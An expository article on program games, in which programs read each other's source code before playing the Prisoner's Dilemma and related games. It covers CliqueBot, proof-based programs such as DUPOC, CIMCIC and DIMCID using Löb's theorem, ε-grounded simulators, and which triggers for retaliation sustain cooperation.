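# What should count as provocation between programs that read each other's code

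## Punishing what a program would do instead of what it did

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of making a move, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing an action. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, mostly through the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the ordinary version of that game, self-interested players betray each other. Programs that can read each other may cooperate instead, provided that each contains an instruction to betray certain opponents. The programmer has to decide beforehand which opponents to betray, and a bad decision can prevent cooperation even when both sides were ready for it.

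### One play and many

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting pays 3 and cooperating pays 2. If the other player defects, defecting pays 0 and cooperating pays −1. Defection earns one point more in either case, so it dominates cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that this argument only requires each player to know its own payoffs. So both defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone.

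When the game is repeated, a defection now can reduce a player's later payoffs. The players must not know which round is the last. If they do, they will defect in that round, which leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Suppose that after every round the two meet again with probability w, and that one of them plays Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other's previous move. Steady cooperation with Tit for Tat is worth 2 + 2w + 2w² + ... = 2/(1 − w). Constant defection earns 3 in the first round and 0 in every later round, so cooperation is better when w is above one third. The same threshold applies to defecting every other round, the other obvious way to exploit Tit for Tat.

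In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described two tournaments he had run between computer programs playing the repeated game. The first drew fourteen entries. The second drew sixty-two, from people who had the detailed analysis of the first. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport submitted Tit for Tat to both, and it won both. Axelrod concluded from the scores that a player should be nice, meaning it is never the first to defect; provocable, meaning it answers an uncalled-for defection with one of its own; forgiving once it has answered; and clear, so that the other player can work out how it behaves and adapt.

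The case for provocability rests partly on the record of Tit for Two Tats, a gentler program that defects only after two defections in a row. It would have won the first tournament had anyone entered it. In the second it came twenty-fourth, and a rival called TESTER, which never defected twice in a row, exploited it badly. A short proof also supports provocability. If a nice strategy never responds to a defection on some particular move, an opponent can defect on that move alone, collect 3 there and 2 on every other move, and so do better than the strategy does against a copy of itself. To hold its place in a population, a nice strategy must therefore be provoked by the very first defection.

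Provocability can also lower a program's score. JOSS, which Johann Joss of Zurich submitted to the first tournament, copied Tit for Tat except that it defected after about one in ten of its opponent's cooperative moves. When the two met, a single defection on the sixth move started a series of alternating reprisals, a second defection started another, and from the twenty-fifth move on both programs defected every time. They finished with 236 and 241 points, while unbroken cooperation would have given each 600.

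It is unclear how far the four rules generalise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tit for Tat came only fourteenth of fifty in the later tournament that most closely copied Axelrod's. The winning entries were far from simple, which counts most against the advice to be clear. The point about provocability has held up better. In a condensed version of *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod admitted that it had surprised him, since he began the project thinking one should be slow to anger. He added that the speed of a response depends on how long it takes to detect what the other player did. On this account, a provocation is a past defection that the program has detected.

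### Reading instead of remembering

Axelrod's programs had no information about each other except the moves so far. His rules excluded binding commitments and any way to be sure of the other player's next move. A program game removes both restrictions, because the submitted code is a commitment and the opponent can read it. The game is also played only once, so a program can't respond to a defection after seeing it. Any retaliation must already be in the code, as a retaliation clause that makes the program defect when it finds a certain feature, its trigger, in the other program.

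Axelrod's advice only partly applies to programs that play a single match. Forgiveness has no use because there is no next move, and niceness is harder to define. "Never be the first to defect" makes sense when moves come in order, and Axelrod didn't need to define "uncalled for" precisely because the record of moves usually showed who had started the conflict. Two programs in a single match have no such record. If each contains a clause that makes it defect against the other, both defections are reprisals and neither came first.

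The current theory slightly extends ordinary game theory. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) starts from a set of admissible programs, each of which must halt and output an action whenever it reads any other program in the set. Choosing a program is then a move in a larger game. Let U(A, B) be the payoff to a player who submits program A against program B. The pair (A, B) is a program equilibrium if neither player gains by switching programs while the other's stays the same, that is, if U(A, B) ≥ U(A′, B) for every alternative program A′ and U(B, A) ≥ U(B′, A) for every alternative B′.

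DefectBot, the program that always defects, is in equilibrium with a copy of itself, since the most anyone can get against it is 0. Reading code therefore makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. To achieve cooperation, a player needs a program that cooperates conditionally, and van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in *Program Equilibrium*, state the condition as "I'll cooperate if he will."

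The rule "do what the other program does" is hard to turn into code. If one program follows it and the other follows "do the opposite of what the other program does", no pair of actions satisfies both rules. If both follow the first rule, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it, and the rule doesn't determine which one results. Implementing the rule by simulation also fails when two such programs meet, because each runs the other to see what it will do, and the simulations never end.

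### CliqueBot, which defects against everyone else

The earliest solution avoids the regress by never asking what the opponent does. It compares texts. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit it to Preston McAfee, who published it in 1984, and J. V. Howard, who published it in 1988. Moshe Tennenholtz, a computer scientist, reproduced it in 2004 and supplied the idea of program equilibrium. Barasz and colleagues call the program CliqueBot. It checks whether the opponent's source code is identical to its own, cooperates if so, and defects otherwise. (A program can contain a full description of its own text by a standard trick known as quining. Alternatively, whoever runs the match can simply hand each program both texts.)

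Two copies of CliqueBot form a program equilibrium. Each copy sees that the other's text matches its own and cooperates, so each player gets 2. If one player submits any other program instead, its text differs from CliqueBot's, so CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then gets 0 if the new program defects and −1 if it cooperates, both less than 2. This argument holds whatever the new program does, even if nobody can work out what that is.

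CliqueBot defects against any program whose source code differs at all from its own. This is the broadest trigger that still allows a program to cooperate with its own kind. CliqueBot defects against CooperateBot, which always cooperates and so cannot harm anyone, just as it does against DefectBot.

CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, also defects against near copies. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of a copy with an added comment, a line written for human readers that the machine skips when it runs the code. Each program finds that the other's text differs from its own and defects, so both get 0. The two programs contain the same instructions, and neither would have lost anything by ignoring the comment. This is needless conflict, meaning mutual defection between two programs that would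 have cooperated under a better-chosen trigger. The same thing happens between a CliqueBot written in C++ and one written in Python.

The mismatched pair is not an equilibrium, because either player would gain by switching to the other's version. But the players submit their programs without having seen each other's, and if both switch, the programs still don't match and still defect. A match becomes less likely as the number of possible versions grows. Two players who each pick at random among ten spellings of CliqueBot will match one time in ten and average 0.2 points, a tenth of what they would get if they always matched. Barasz and colleagues expected a population of such programs to look like "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

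A player could add a list of approved texts and cooperate with any program on it. Barasz and colleagues consider this only a partial repair, because somebody has to decide in advance which programs belong on the list and check that each would cooperate in return, and the program does none of that reasoning itself. Comparing behaviour instead of text would be better still, but van der Hoek and his co-authors regard this as unrealistic in a full programming language and work with a simplified one. In later work, programs search for proofs about each other and can cooperate even when their wording differs.

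### Two ways to get a trigger wrong

A trigger for punishment can miss an exploiter or punish a harmless program. CliqueBot makes only the second error. It never cooperates with a program that defects against it, and Barasz and colleagues call any program with that property unexploitable. But it also defects against a great many harmless programs.

Of the two errors, only cooperating with a program that defects can break an equilibrium. Take any program A that cooperates with its own copy, so that two players who submit it get 2 each. In the table above, a player can get more than 2 only by defecting on a cooperator, which gives 3. A player can therefore gain by switching from A if and only if some program defects against A while A cooperates with it. Such a program breaks the equilibrium however rare it is, because any player can submit it. Punishing harmless programs doesn't affect this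 condition, so two copies of CliqueBot are in equilibrium even though CliqueBot and a copy of it with an added comment defect against each other.

The harm done by a wrongful punishment depends on the victim. A program that defects against CooperateBot gets 3 instead of 2, so the punisher gains in that match and only the harmless program loses. (Barasz and colleagues go further and consider it a waste to cooperate with CooperateBot.) If the victim reads the retaliation clause and defects in response, both programs get 0 instead of 2. By comparison, a program that fails to detect an exploiter loses only one point, getting −1 instead of 0.

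Those numbers give a rough idea of when a program should cooperate with an opponent it is unsure about. Suppose it cannot tell whether the opponent will exploit its cooperation or match whatever it does, and that a share q of such opponents will match. Cooperating earns 2q − (1 − q), or 3q − 1, on average, while defecting earns 0 against either kind. Cooperating is therefore better when q is more than a third. But once players learn that a program cooperates with opponents it cannot classify, they have a reason to write hard-to-classify programs that defect, and q falls.

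A good trigger must spare harmless programs without leaving a gap that an exploiter could be written to fit. The most direct candidate is a predicted defection. The program defects when its analysis shows that the opponent will defect against it or, more strictly, when the analysis fails to show that the opponent will cooperate. Another candidate is the opponent's conduct in a hypothetical case, such as what it would have done if the program reading it had been a defector. A program might also treat unanalyzable code, or a refusal to show code, as provocation. Finally, a program might defect against an opponent whose code defects against somebody else, even if that opponent treats the program itself well.

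## A program that would defect against you

The narrowest trigger is a predicted defection. A program that uses it defects only if the opponent's code would defect when given the program's own code as input. The program ignores how the opponent's code is written, so, unlike CliqueBot, it isn't provoked by an added comment or a different programming language. The prediction is difficult because the opponent may also be predicting what the program will do, and may base its action on the result.

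### Simulations that never finish

The obvious method is to run the opponent's code, with one's own code as its input, and copy the result. This works against simple opponents such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, which return an answer at once, and CliqueBot, which first compares two texts. It also works if the players submit their programs in turn. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Filan (2026), the computer scientist points out that if one player submits a simulator first, the other has a reason to answer with a program that cooperates.

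The method fails when both players submit it. Program A runs program B on A's code, the simulated B begins by running A on B's code, and so on without end.

A time limit doesn't help. Suppose each program gives up after a million steps. The simulated opponent also needs a million steps to give up, and the program simulating it has already used a few steps getting started. The outer program therefore always reaches its limit first and takes whatever default action its code specifies, without having learned anything about the opponent from the simulation.

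### Searching for a proof instead

A program can sometimes establish what another program does without running it, by proving a statement about its code. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise it defects. Axioms about numbers can be used to reason about programs because we can encode any program as a number. Barasz and colleagues credit the first proof of how FairBot plays against itself to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

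Strictly speaking, FairBot isn't a program, since no procedure can decide in every case whether a statement has a proof. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives code for a version that can be written, called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC(k) searches every string of up to k characters, in alphabetical order, for a valid proof that the opponent cooperates when given DUPOC(k)'s source code. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects. The number k is its proof budget.

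The proof-length limit k matters even against trivial opponents. DefectBot obviously always defects, but nobody can prove it in ten characters. Critch and colleagues reckon that a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, would be enough in any reasonable proof language. The same goes for proving that CooperateBot cooperates, so DUPOC defects against CooperateBot when k is tiny and cooperates when k is large.

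For large k, DUPOC(k) cooperates with its own copy, a result that is much harder to guess. Each copy cooperates only after finding a proof that the other cooperates, and neither is programmed to go first. It can seem that the proof would have to show that A proves that B proves that A proves, and so on, which no finite proof could do, so both searches would fail and both programs would defect. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, giving them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups, and about 95% predicted defection. Critch had earlier reported that every one of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face the question, himself included, got it wrong at first.

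### Löb's theorem

The explanation comes from a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for the statement "P has a proof" in some fixed system, such as Peano Arithmetic. Löb's theorem says:

If the system proves □P → P, then the system proves P.

The condition □P → P means "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, the system can prove this condition only for statements P that it also proves outright, although it looks like a truism that one could prove for any P. Take P to be 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, the condition then amounts to the claim that the system never proves 0 = 1, which means that the system is consistent. If the system proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1, and so be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

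With two FairBots, the code itself supplies the condition. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The second cooperates if A has a proof, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A. Now suppose that "A and B" has a proof. Then A has a proof and B has a proof, and the two conditionals give B and A. So:

□(A and B) → (A and B)

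The system can prove this line because it follows from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves "A and B", so both searches find a proof of mutual cooperation and both programs cooperate.

A finite proof can avoid the endless chain by using a sentence that refers to itself, as the proof of Löb's theorem does. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate", which logicians can construct by a standard method.

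1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that Ψ has a proof.
2. Ψ says that if it has a proof, both programs cooperate. Combining this with step 1 gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. Both programs search for exactly such a proof, so they find it and cooperate. Hence if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.
4. Step 3 is what Ψ says, so the argument so far is a proof of Ψ.
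5. Since Ψ has a proof, step 3 now gives cooperation without any "if".

Neither program has to go first. Steps 1 to 3 only concern what would happen if a proof existed, and step 4 turns that reasoning into the proof.

### Proofs of limited length

Löb's original theorem doesn't limit proof length, but DUPOC stops at k characters. Critch proved a bounded version. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let p[k] be a statement about the number k. If the system proves that □ₖp[k] → p[k] for every k above some value, then there is a threshold such that the system proves, in a single proof, that p[k] holds for every k above it.

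Let p[k] be the statement "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC(k) finds it and cooperates, so the theorem's condition holds. The theorem then gives a single proof, of fixed length, that covers all large budgets. Applying it to a particular budget only requires writing out the number k, which takes roughly as many characters as k has digits, so the whole proof fits within k characters once k is big enough. If the budget is too small to hold the proof, the two copies defect against each other. The theorem doesn't specify how big the budget has to be.

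The two programs don't need to have the same code. Critch proved that two differently written programs with different budgets will cooperate if both budgets are large and each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does. Each program must also allow itself some extra proof length when its opponent's code is long. In the unbounded case, Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can search for proofs in different logical systems, including some that contradict each other, provided the systems have enough in common for the Löb argument to work.

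The outcome depends on which action the programs try to prove. Löb's theorem applies whether the action is good or bad, and Oesterheld remarks in his interview with Filan that one could call the two actions A and B. Two programs that play A on finding a proof that the other plays A will both play A. Filan compares this to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy, which had better be a good one. CUPOD looks for a proof that its opponent defects and cooperates if it finds none, so it and its copy both defect.

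Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions might use self-fulfilling prophecies to cooperate. Suppose two organisations each have a policy of cooperating once they conclude that the other will, and each has inspected the other's rules, staff and culture. They sign a joint statement predicting that they will cooperate. The statement is circular and contains no penalty for breaking it. But anyone at either organisation who reads it together with the inspection records can conclude that the other side will cooperate, and the policies then make the prediction true. This is an analogy, because the formal proofs don't cover people reading documents.

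### Why no opponent can exploit DUPOC

DUPOC's safety is much easier to prove than its cooperation. The only assumption needed for safety is that the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. DUPOC(k) cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and since the system is sound, the opponent does cooperate. DUPOC(k) is therefore unexploitable, whoever the opponent is and however small the budget.

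When k is large, two copies of DUPOC(k) form a program equilibrium. They cooperate with each other, and a player could get more than 2 only by defecting while DUPOC cooperates, which no program can do. A DUPOC whose budget is too small misses opportunities to cooperate, but it still can't be exploited.

In 2026 Duclaux and colleagues checked the proofs by machine. They wrote them in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, verifies every step. Earlier versions had assumed that a system can confirm one of its own proofs with a second proof whose length is proportional to the first. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for one particular system, Peano Arithmetic with extra symbols for the two actions. Their bound lets the second proof's length grow as a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because the Löb argument only needs to confirm proofs far shorter than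 k. Proving the bound took about 96,000 of the 159,000 lines of Lean. AI agents wrote most of the code, but this doesn't affect whether the theorems are correct, because the kernel checks every one.

The result also holds without certainty about what the other program will do. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that cooperates with probability q if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large budgets and q of at least one half, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 0.95.

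A more serious objection is the amount of computation DUPOC needs. The number of strings it has to check grows exponentially with k, and Duclaux and colleagues proved theorems about how the programs behave because running the searches would be impractical. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search makes no difference to the theorem. If the programmer puts the proof of mutual cooperation at the top of the list, both copies find it in a fraction of a second. This helps against opponents that the programmer foresaw. For others, the program would need something like the search methods of existing proof software, and Critch and colleagues left open whether DUPOC could then run on an ordinary computer.

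Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, so any proof search may fail against such an opponent. One can still run the network and see what it does, which raises the question of whether simulation can be made to end.

### A simulation that sometimes stops

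In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) repaired simulation by adding one line. His program, the ε-grounded Fair Bot, cooperates with some small probability ε without simulating the opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program with its own code as input and copies the result.

When two copies meet, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain. With ε = 0.1, a match needs nine simulations on average, and the chance that the chain goes on for more than a hundred is below one in 30,000. When the chain ends, the innermost run has cooperated. Each run above it copies the move of the run below, so the two programs cooperate every time, even though each run has only a one in ten chance of cooperating without running a simulation.

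Oesterheld compares the program to Tit for Tat. The innermost run cooperates without any information, as Tit for Tat does in its first round, and every run above it copies the other side's previous move. The chain of simulations thus replaces the repeated game, and 1 − ε is the probability of another round.

To see whether the program deters defection, suppose an opponent cooperates with probability p when it receives the program's code. The grounded program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. In the payoff table, a player gains 3 points if the other cooperates and gives up 1 point by cooperating itself. So the opponent earns, on average,

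3[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 3ε + p(2 − 3ε).

If ε is below 2/3, this payoff rises with p, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. With ε = 0.1, an opponent that always defects earns 0.3, and one that cooperates half the time earns 1.15. The condition is the same as for Tit for Tat, which deters defection when the chance of another round is above one third.

This calculation relies on the opponent behaving the same way in the simulation as in the match. The opponent can't tell them apart if it receives the same input in both. An opponent that could tell them apart would cooperate whenever it was being simulated, defect in the real match and collect 3 every time.

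Unlike DUPOC, the grounded program can be exploited. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so it loses ε points on average while DefectBot gains 3ε. Two copies of the grounded program are still in equilibrium. When programs involve no chance, a single successful exploiter breaks an equilibrium because it gets 3 every time. Against the grounded program, a constant defector gets 3 in only a fraction ε of matches and 0 in the rest. A smaller ε reduces the loss to defectors but lengthens the chain of simulations. With ε = 0.01, two copies need 99 simulations on average.

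### Do the two kinds cooperate with each other?

Two players who both want to punish only predicted defections might submit different programs, one a proof-searcher and the other a simulator. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that these methods are compatible, so the players avoid the mutual defection that occurs between two incompatible CliqueBots.

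The proof uses Löb's theorem again. Let G be the statement that the grounded program cooperates with DUPOC. If G has a proof, DUPOC finds it and cooperates. If DUPOC cooperates, so does the grounded program, since it either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC. Hence □G → G, and by Löb's theorem, G has a proof. DUPOC finds that proof, so both programs cooperate. Oesterheld assumes unlimited proof search here and regards the bounded case as a minor complication.

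The pair is also an equilibrium for any ε above zero and up to 2/3. Two grounded programs with different values of ε also cooperate, even if one value is zero. So a plain simulator, which never finishes against its own copy, does finish against a grounded one.

The agreement extends to some variants, such as PrudentBot, which also tests how its opponent treats DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with the grounded program unless PrudentBot's required rate of defection against DefectBot is higher than 1 − ε, the grounded program's actual rate. CliqueBot still doesn't cooperate with any of them, because none of them has the same source code as CliqueBot.

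### More players and other games

The chain of simulations stays manageable because each run starts at most one more. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, and each of those would simulate two more. Cooper and colleagues calculate that if each program runs both simulations with probability 1 − ε, the process ends with probability at most ε/(1 − ε) when ε is below one half. For ε = 0.1, the process continues forever with probability at least 8/9.

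A program can avoid this by simulating just one of the other players, chosen at random. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where each cooperator gives every player 1 point and each defector keeps 2 for itself, this method supports full cooperation for ε up to one third. Punishment in this game falls on everyone, so a program doesn't have to know who is to blame.

In other games, the punisher needs to know what provoked a defection. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, players 2 and 3 can each either give every player 3 points or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can only move 3 points from one of them to the other. Player 2 gains 5 points by defecting, so deterring it requires player 1 to take 3 points from it and player 3 to defect in return, which withholds another 3. But if player 1 simulates only player 3 and sees it defect, it can't tell whether player 3 started the conflict or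 is punishing player 2.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program draw a random position in an imagined series of rounds. In the first round, a program acts without any history. In a later round, it simulates all the programs in every earlier round, then acts on the full record, which shows who defected first. It places the simulated programs in earlier rounds by giving them its own sequence of random numbers with the first few removed. The simulations can't go back beyond the first round, so the process ends. In the three-player example, this supports cooperation if ε is below one sixth. The programs also need to store results they have already computed, because otherwise duplicate simulations make the expected running time infinite for small ε, even though the process is certain to end.

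How much cooperation programs can sustain by running one another depends on whether they can read the same random numbers. If they can, they can sustain any achievable set of average payoffs that gives each player strictly more than the others could hold it down to. If each program has only its own random numbers, some cooperative outcomes are out of reach. Cooper and colleagues imagine three pirates with 30 gold pieces, who get 10 each if all cooperate. If one defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both of them hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. A pirate's program can defect on only some of its random draws, so that often the other two don't both detect the defection, and one lawyer alone doesn't help. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that only run one another, each with its own random numbers, cannot keep all three pirates cooperating.

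The problem goes away when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma in the table above is such a game, since a player gains 3 if the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating.

Even with two players, one simulation may not be enough. Suppose player 1 has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to player 2, in which case they double to 6. Player 2 then either returns 4 or keeps everything. Player 1 sends the money only if player 2 returns it in a simulation, and player 2 is greedy with probability q. Player 2 then earns (1 − q)(2 + 4q) on average, which for small q is more than the 2 it would earn by always returning the money. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if player 2 returns it in both, player 2 earns (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) on average, which is never more than 2. Cooper and colleagues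 show that this works if player 2 submits a program that returns the money, since that program simulates nobody and can't start an endless chain of simulations.

### Conduct towards everyone else

DUPOC and the grounded program both base their decision only on what the opponent does when given their own code. Suppose a program cooperates with DUPOC but defects against every other program. Given a large enough budget, DUPOC proves that this opponent will cooperate with it, and so cooperates too, even though the same opponent would take 3 points from CooperateBot. The grounded program would likewise cooperate with an opponent that cooperates with it and defects against everyone else, because it never runs the opponent on any code but its own.

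Their decisions also don't depend on why the opponent cooperates. Both programs cooperate with CooperateBot, which would have cooperated even if they had defected. Barasz and colleagues consider this FairBot's main fault.

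## What the other program would do if you acted differently

Predicting a defection doesn't explain it. The opponent may defect against everybody, or it may defect only because its own analysis shows a defection coming the other way. To tell these cases apart, a program has to work out how the opponent's action depends on its own. When program A reads program B, it may find any of three things:

- B defects against A as A stands.
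- B would defect if A defected.
- B would defect even if A cooperated.

DUPOC and the grounded simulator only check what B does when it plays them as written. The conditional statements show whether A could gain by cooperating. If B would defect even if A cooperated, A can't get more than 0. If B would defect only if A defected, A can get 2 by cooperating.

### Retaliation clauses as threats

"It would defect if I defected" is true of every program that can keep cooperation in equilibrium, even though it sounds hostile. If a program makes no random choices, cooperation with its own copy is an equilibrium only if the program never cooperates with a defector, so its code contains at least one branch that ends in defection. CliqueBot and DUPOC both have such a branch, and the grounded simulator defects against DefectBot whenever it runs a simulation.

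Suppose a programmer treats every such branch as a provocation and writes a program that defects against any opponent whose code would defect against anybody. This program defects against CliqueBot and DUPOC, and both defect in return. It also defects against a copy of itself, because its own code would defect against somebody. It cooperates only with programs that cooperate with everyone, such as CooperateBot. Two players who both submit it get 0 each, but they would get 2 each if both submitted DUPOC.

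A retaliation clause is a threat that does not hurt an opponent that cooperates. When two copies of DUPOC with large budgets meet, both cooperate and their defecting branches never run. Those branches still sustain cooperation, because they determine what a player would get by submitting a different program.

Game theorists have studied the same effect without programs. Ordinary game theory assumes that when one player changes strategy, the others carry on with theirs. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) drops this assumption. A translucent player may believe that the others would notice a change of strategy and respond to it.

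In an example from Halpern and Pass, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain r and costs the other firm a large amount p, so suing is the dominant choice. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and believes that a plan to sue would leak with probability ε and that the other firm would then sue too. Suing earns r − εp on average, while peace earns 0, so neither firm sues if εp is greater than r. Halpern and Pass also remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

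Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, worked out the general condition for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. Consider a player who intends to cooperate and thinks the other will cooperate with probability β. The player also believes that the other would notice a change of plan with probability α, and would then defect. Cooperating earns βb − c on average. Defecting earns (1 − α)βb, since the other player's cooperation survives only if the change goes unnoticed. So cooperating is at least as good when

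αβb ≥ c.

In the payoff table above, b is 3 and c is 1, so αβ must be at least one third. A player who is sure the other will cooperate needs a detection probability of at least one third, the same threshold as for Tit for Tat and the grounded simulator.

In this theory, only the player's belief about how the other player would act matters, even if it is wrong. Capraro and Halpern use the theory to explain why strangers cooperate in laboratory games played over computers, where players can't detect each other's intentions. They suggest that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, where their faces can reveal a plan to defect. They cite an experiment by Shafir and Tversky in which 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice but only 63% when they didn't. The theory predicts such a gap, because a choice that is already known can't depend on what the player does. The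 evidence is indirect, however, because Capraro and Halpern had no measurements of how transparent people believe they are. They accept that a rival theory, in which players also care about total welfare and about whoever does worst, explains the same patterns in these games.

In a program game, B's response is written in its code, so a player who considers submitting A′ instead of A can check what B would do on reading A′. A program will carry out a threat even when this hurts the player who submitted it. Halpern and Pass rule out such threats by requiring each player to believe that the others would remain rational if that player changed strategy in any way.

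The difference shows in another of their games. Two players each announce a whole number from 1 to, say, 10. Both receive the smaller number, and if the numbers differ, the player with the larger one gets an extra half point. Announcing 1 earns exactly 1, while any other number earns at least 1.5, so no rational player announces 1. With 1 ruled out, announcing 2 earns at most 2, while any higher number earns at least 2.5. Repeating this reasoning eliminates every number except 10.

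Both players can end up with only 2 each in equilibrium, although they could have had 10 each. Suppose each player submits a program that announces 2 to an exact copy of itself and 1 to any other program. A player who switches to another program gets at most 1.5, so neither has a reason to switch. The threat to announce 1 works even though the punisher loses at least half a point by carrying it out.

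Retaliation doesn't have this problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since defecting against a defector earns 0 instead of −1. Critch and colleagues doubt that the rationality assumptions behind translucent players fit today's software and institutions, but think the results are a reason to design more translucent ones.

### Searching for a conditional

Because retaliation doesn't harm cooperators, a better trigger would be set off only by opponents that would defect even if the program cooperated. Critch and colleagues define two programs that search for proofs of conditional statements about their own cooperation.

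CIMCIC stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation". It searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that if CIMCIC cooperates with the opponent, the opponent cooperates with CIMCIC. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection") searches for a proof that if it cooperates, the opponent defects. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Critch and colleagues intended it to defect pre-emptively against opponents that would exploit its cooperation.

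CIMCIC is unexploitable. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that its cooperation implies its opponent's. The proof system is sound, so whenever CIMCIC cooperates, its opponent does too. This holds for every opponent and every budget.

Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate when their budgets are large, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's. Suppose there is a short proof that both cooperate. A few more lines turn it into a proof of each copy's conditional, because a conditional is true whenever its "then" part is. Both copies would find these proofs and cooperate. Since a short proof of mutual cooperation would lead to mutual cooperation, the bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. The same argument works for CIMCIC against DUPOC.

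CIMCIC and DUPOC behave alike in practice, although CIMCIC's test looks easier to pass because DUPOC requires an unconditional proof that the opponent cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues worked out how twelve programs play against one another with large budgets, and CIMCIC chose the same action as DUPOC against all twelve. Nine of the 78 pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, and for these they assumed that the proofs do not fit within the budget.

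CIMCIC against CUPOD is one of the nine, and Critch and colleagues had left its outcome open. If CIMCIC finds its proof, both programs cooperate. If it doesn't, CIMCIC defects, and CUPOD defects too if it can prove this in time. Duclaux and colleagues showed that either program's search can succeed only if the proof system can show, in about k characters, that no proof of about that length leads to a contradiction. Nobody knows whether it can.

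### Why DIMCID defects against everyone

Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against every opponent once its budget is large enough. This includes CooperateBot, which cooperates whatever it reads. Critch and colleagues had set that pairing as an exercise, marked "easy", and incorrectly gave mutual cooperation as the answer.

The proof depends on what "if" means in logic. "If X, then Y" is true whenever X is false or Y is true, even if X and Y are unrelated. Logicians call this material implication.

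Let p be the statement that DIMCID defects against the opponent, and q the statement that the opponent defects against DIMCID. DIMCID searches for a proof of "if not p, then q", which means the same as "p or q". It defects exactly when it finds one within k characters, so

p ↔ □ₖ(p or q).

1. Suppose p has a proof somewhat shorter than k characters.
2. "p or q" follows from p in one more step, so it has a proof within the budget.
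3. DIMCID finds that proof and defects, which makes p true.
4. So if p has a proof, p is true. By Löb's theorem, p then has a proof when k is large, and DIMCID defects.

The argument never uses q, the claim that the opponent defects, so the opponent's code makes no difference. Against CooperateBot, q is false, but "p or q" is still true because DIMCID defects. CUPOD, which searches for a proof that its opponent defects, falls into a similar loop with a copy of itself, but that loop depends on the opponent's code, so CUPOD still cooperates with CooperateBot.

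A larger budget therefore makes DIMCID worse at its intended job. If the budget is too small to hold any proof, DIMCID cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot, and if the budget is large, it always defects, just as DefectBot does. The theorem also settles the outcome of DUPOC against DIMCID, another question that Critch and colleagues had left open. Because DIMCID defects, DUPOC cannot find a proof that DIMCID cooperates, so DUPOC defects too.

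*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the same trap for an agent with no opponent. The agent can take either $5 or $10, and it searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. Suppose it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings $5 and taking the $10 brings nothing. It then takes the $5. Since it doesn't take the $10, the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true by material implication. A proof of these claims would therefore make them true, so by Löb's theorem they are provable, and the agent takes the $5. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof.

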